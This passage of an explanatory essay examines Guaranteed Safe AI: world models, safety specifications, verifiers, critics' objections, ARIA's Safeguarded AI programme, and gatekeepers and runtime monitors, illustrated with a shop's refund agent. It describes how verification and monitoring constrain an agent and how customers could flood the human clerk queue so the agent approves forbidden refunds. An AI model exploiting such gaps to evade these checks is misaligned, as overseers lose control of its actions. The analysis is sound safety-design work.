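Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend proofs from a system's outputs to their effects on the world. Their approach, Guaranteed Safe AI, has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't. The AI's outputs take effect only after they pass verification.

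Some researchers argue that tests alone can't justify high confidence in a dangerous system, and compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. With better engineering theory, the failure rate has since fallen below 0.4 per cent per decade.

Andrew Dickson objects that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. For example, engineers verified software on the Perseverance Mars lander, which showed that the program wouldn't fail because of its own bugs but didn't show that the craft would land. Dickson also doubts that anyone can model the most serious threats. To predict whether a new virus is harmful, researchers would have to simulate a human body over years, and in 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Even a perfect model would need measurements of the body's initial state that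 nobody can make. Someone who receives a proof about a machine also can't easily check that the proof describes the machine in front of them.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, supports formal verification as one method among several but thinks many claims for it are exaggerated. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues that even a small language model has far too many weights to verify. He thinks a world model doesn't solve the problem, because its developers then have to show that it matches reality. He would rather they spent that time working out directly what could go wrong. He also rejects building verified tools instead of general AI, because he thinks such tools would perform worse than machine learning at many tasks and anyone could turn a tool into an agent by running it in a loop.

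The proposal avoids the problem with weights because its verifier checks what the AI produces, so nobody has to analyze the network. As Hatfield-Dodds says, this shifts the burden to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model doesn't have to predict everything, because it can list all the things a person might do, and the proof then has to cover each of them. They add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but they can still be false.

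The two sides of the debate about viruses are partly arguing about different claims. One of the proposal's co-authors has replied that a machine for making DNA wouldn't have to predict what a sequence does to the body. It could accept only sequences from a list approved by a biosafety board. The list is a bounded input domain, and it makes the proof much easier because experts have already assessed the sequences, which is the difficult part. But the machine would refuse every harmless new sequence until the board had reviewed it. Another co-author has conceded that the approach isn't promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open. For the shop, this would mean that the guarantee covers the payments but not the conversation.

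The largest attempt to put the proposal into practice, the Safeguarded AI programme, has changed direction. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set it up to show that advanced AI can work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the programme had dropped a planned phase of machine-learning research because he now expected ordinary AI progress to deliver many of the capabilities that phase was meant to develop. He named a verified firewall for critical infrastructure as the leading candidate for a first demonstration.

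In May 2026, Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that the programme had moved 18 million pounds to tools for modelling and proof. She also considered timely international agreement on verified gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme now starts with cybersecurity. The reasons for these changes concern the pace of AI and politics, so the changes don't show that world models failed. But they bring the programme closer to what its critics thought feasible, since software is much easier to describe exactly than a human body.

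Dickson accepts that AI will probably help find proofs, but expects it to come too late to help much with building the models and specifications that the proofs rely on. Ammann writes that as proof search improves, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to examine.

### Handing over what nobody verified

The obvious remedy is to let the agent act only on inputs inside the verified domain and send the rest to a clerk. This requires a reliable way to tell which inputs are inside.

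| Domain | How software checks an input | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Box of amounts and ages | Compares each number with its limits | A wrong record |
| List of messages | Looks for an exact match | Nothing, but it rejects almost every new wording |
| Order form with fixed choices | Checks each field | A false answer |
| Box of embeddings | Compares each number with its limits | A message inside the box with a different meaning |
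| Assumptions of a world model | Compares predictions with observations | An error that causes no visible discrepancy |

How many requests the clerk must handle depends on where the requirement applies. The simplified scoring network has a proof for refunds of 800 to 1,000 dollars on purchases 60 to 100 days old. Assuming again that all amounts up to 1,000 dollars and all ages up to 100 days are equally likely, 92 per cent of requests fall outside that box. If the clerk handled all of them, the agent would refuse the other 8 per cent and never approve anything. But the shop's new rule only concerns large refunds after 50 days, so the clerk only needs to handle the 2 per cent of requests that are for large refunds from 50 to 59 days, where there is no proof.

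A rule about what the agent writes applies to every conversation. If the shop verified the agent only on the 12 wordings of the jacket message, nearly every real customer would go to the clerk, because their messages would be worded differently. The shop could make the domain finite by replacing free text with a form that offers fixed choices, but then it would hardly need a language model.

Pérez-Acle measured a similar loss for gatekeepers. A gatekeeper needs a checkable list that contains every program it must admit and none that it must refuse, but it can be wrong about the rest. The verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to an operating-system kernel, works this way and admits only programs it can prove safe. In Pérez-Acle's tests on very small abstract programs, the simplest list for "never perform the forbidden action" admitted 71.9 per cent of the safe programs with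 three states, but only 47.3 per cent of those with five. For "never let the output depend on a secret", the share fell from 35.3 to 10.9 per cent. More careful analysis can lose far less. On a different set of 483,641 short programs, it settled the forbidden-action property for 98.2 per cent.

A monitor has to check assumptions about the world while the agent runs. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues propose monitors that check whether the car is still in the conditions covered by its world model, and switch to a backup system if it isn't. Such a monitor can sometimes detect that the world model is wrong. This answers critics who have asked why a system with a guarantee needs a monitor, since the guarantee depends on that model. In the shop, a monitor could stop all payments if half of the orders suddenly had the same purchase date. This would catch the failed database move but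 probably miss a single wrong date.

The backup also has to be safe. A shop can make a customer wait for a clerk, but switching off the controller of a moving car is dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving a system for a limited time, after which it has to pass verification again or shut down safely. The refund agent could similarly start each conversation without saved notes, so that a false claim in one conversation can't affect the next, but customers would then have to repeat what they had already explained.

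Customers partly control how many requests go to the clerk. If 2 per cent of 5,000 daily requests go to the clerk and each takes five minutes, that is more than eight hours of work a day. A group of customers could create a backlog by submitting hundreds of refund requests for purchases between 50 and 59 days old. If the shop then lets the agent decide those requests to clear the queue, the agent will approve large refunds that the new rule forbids.
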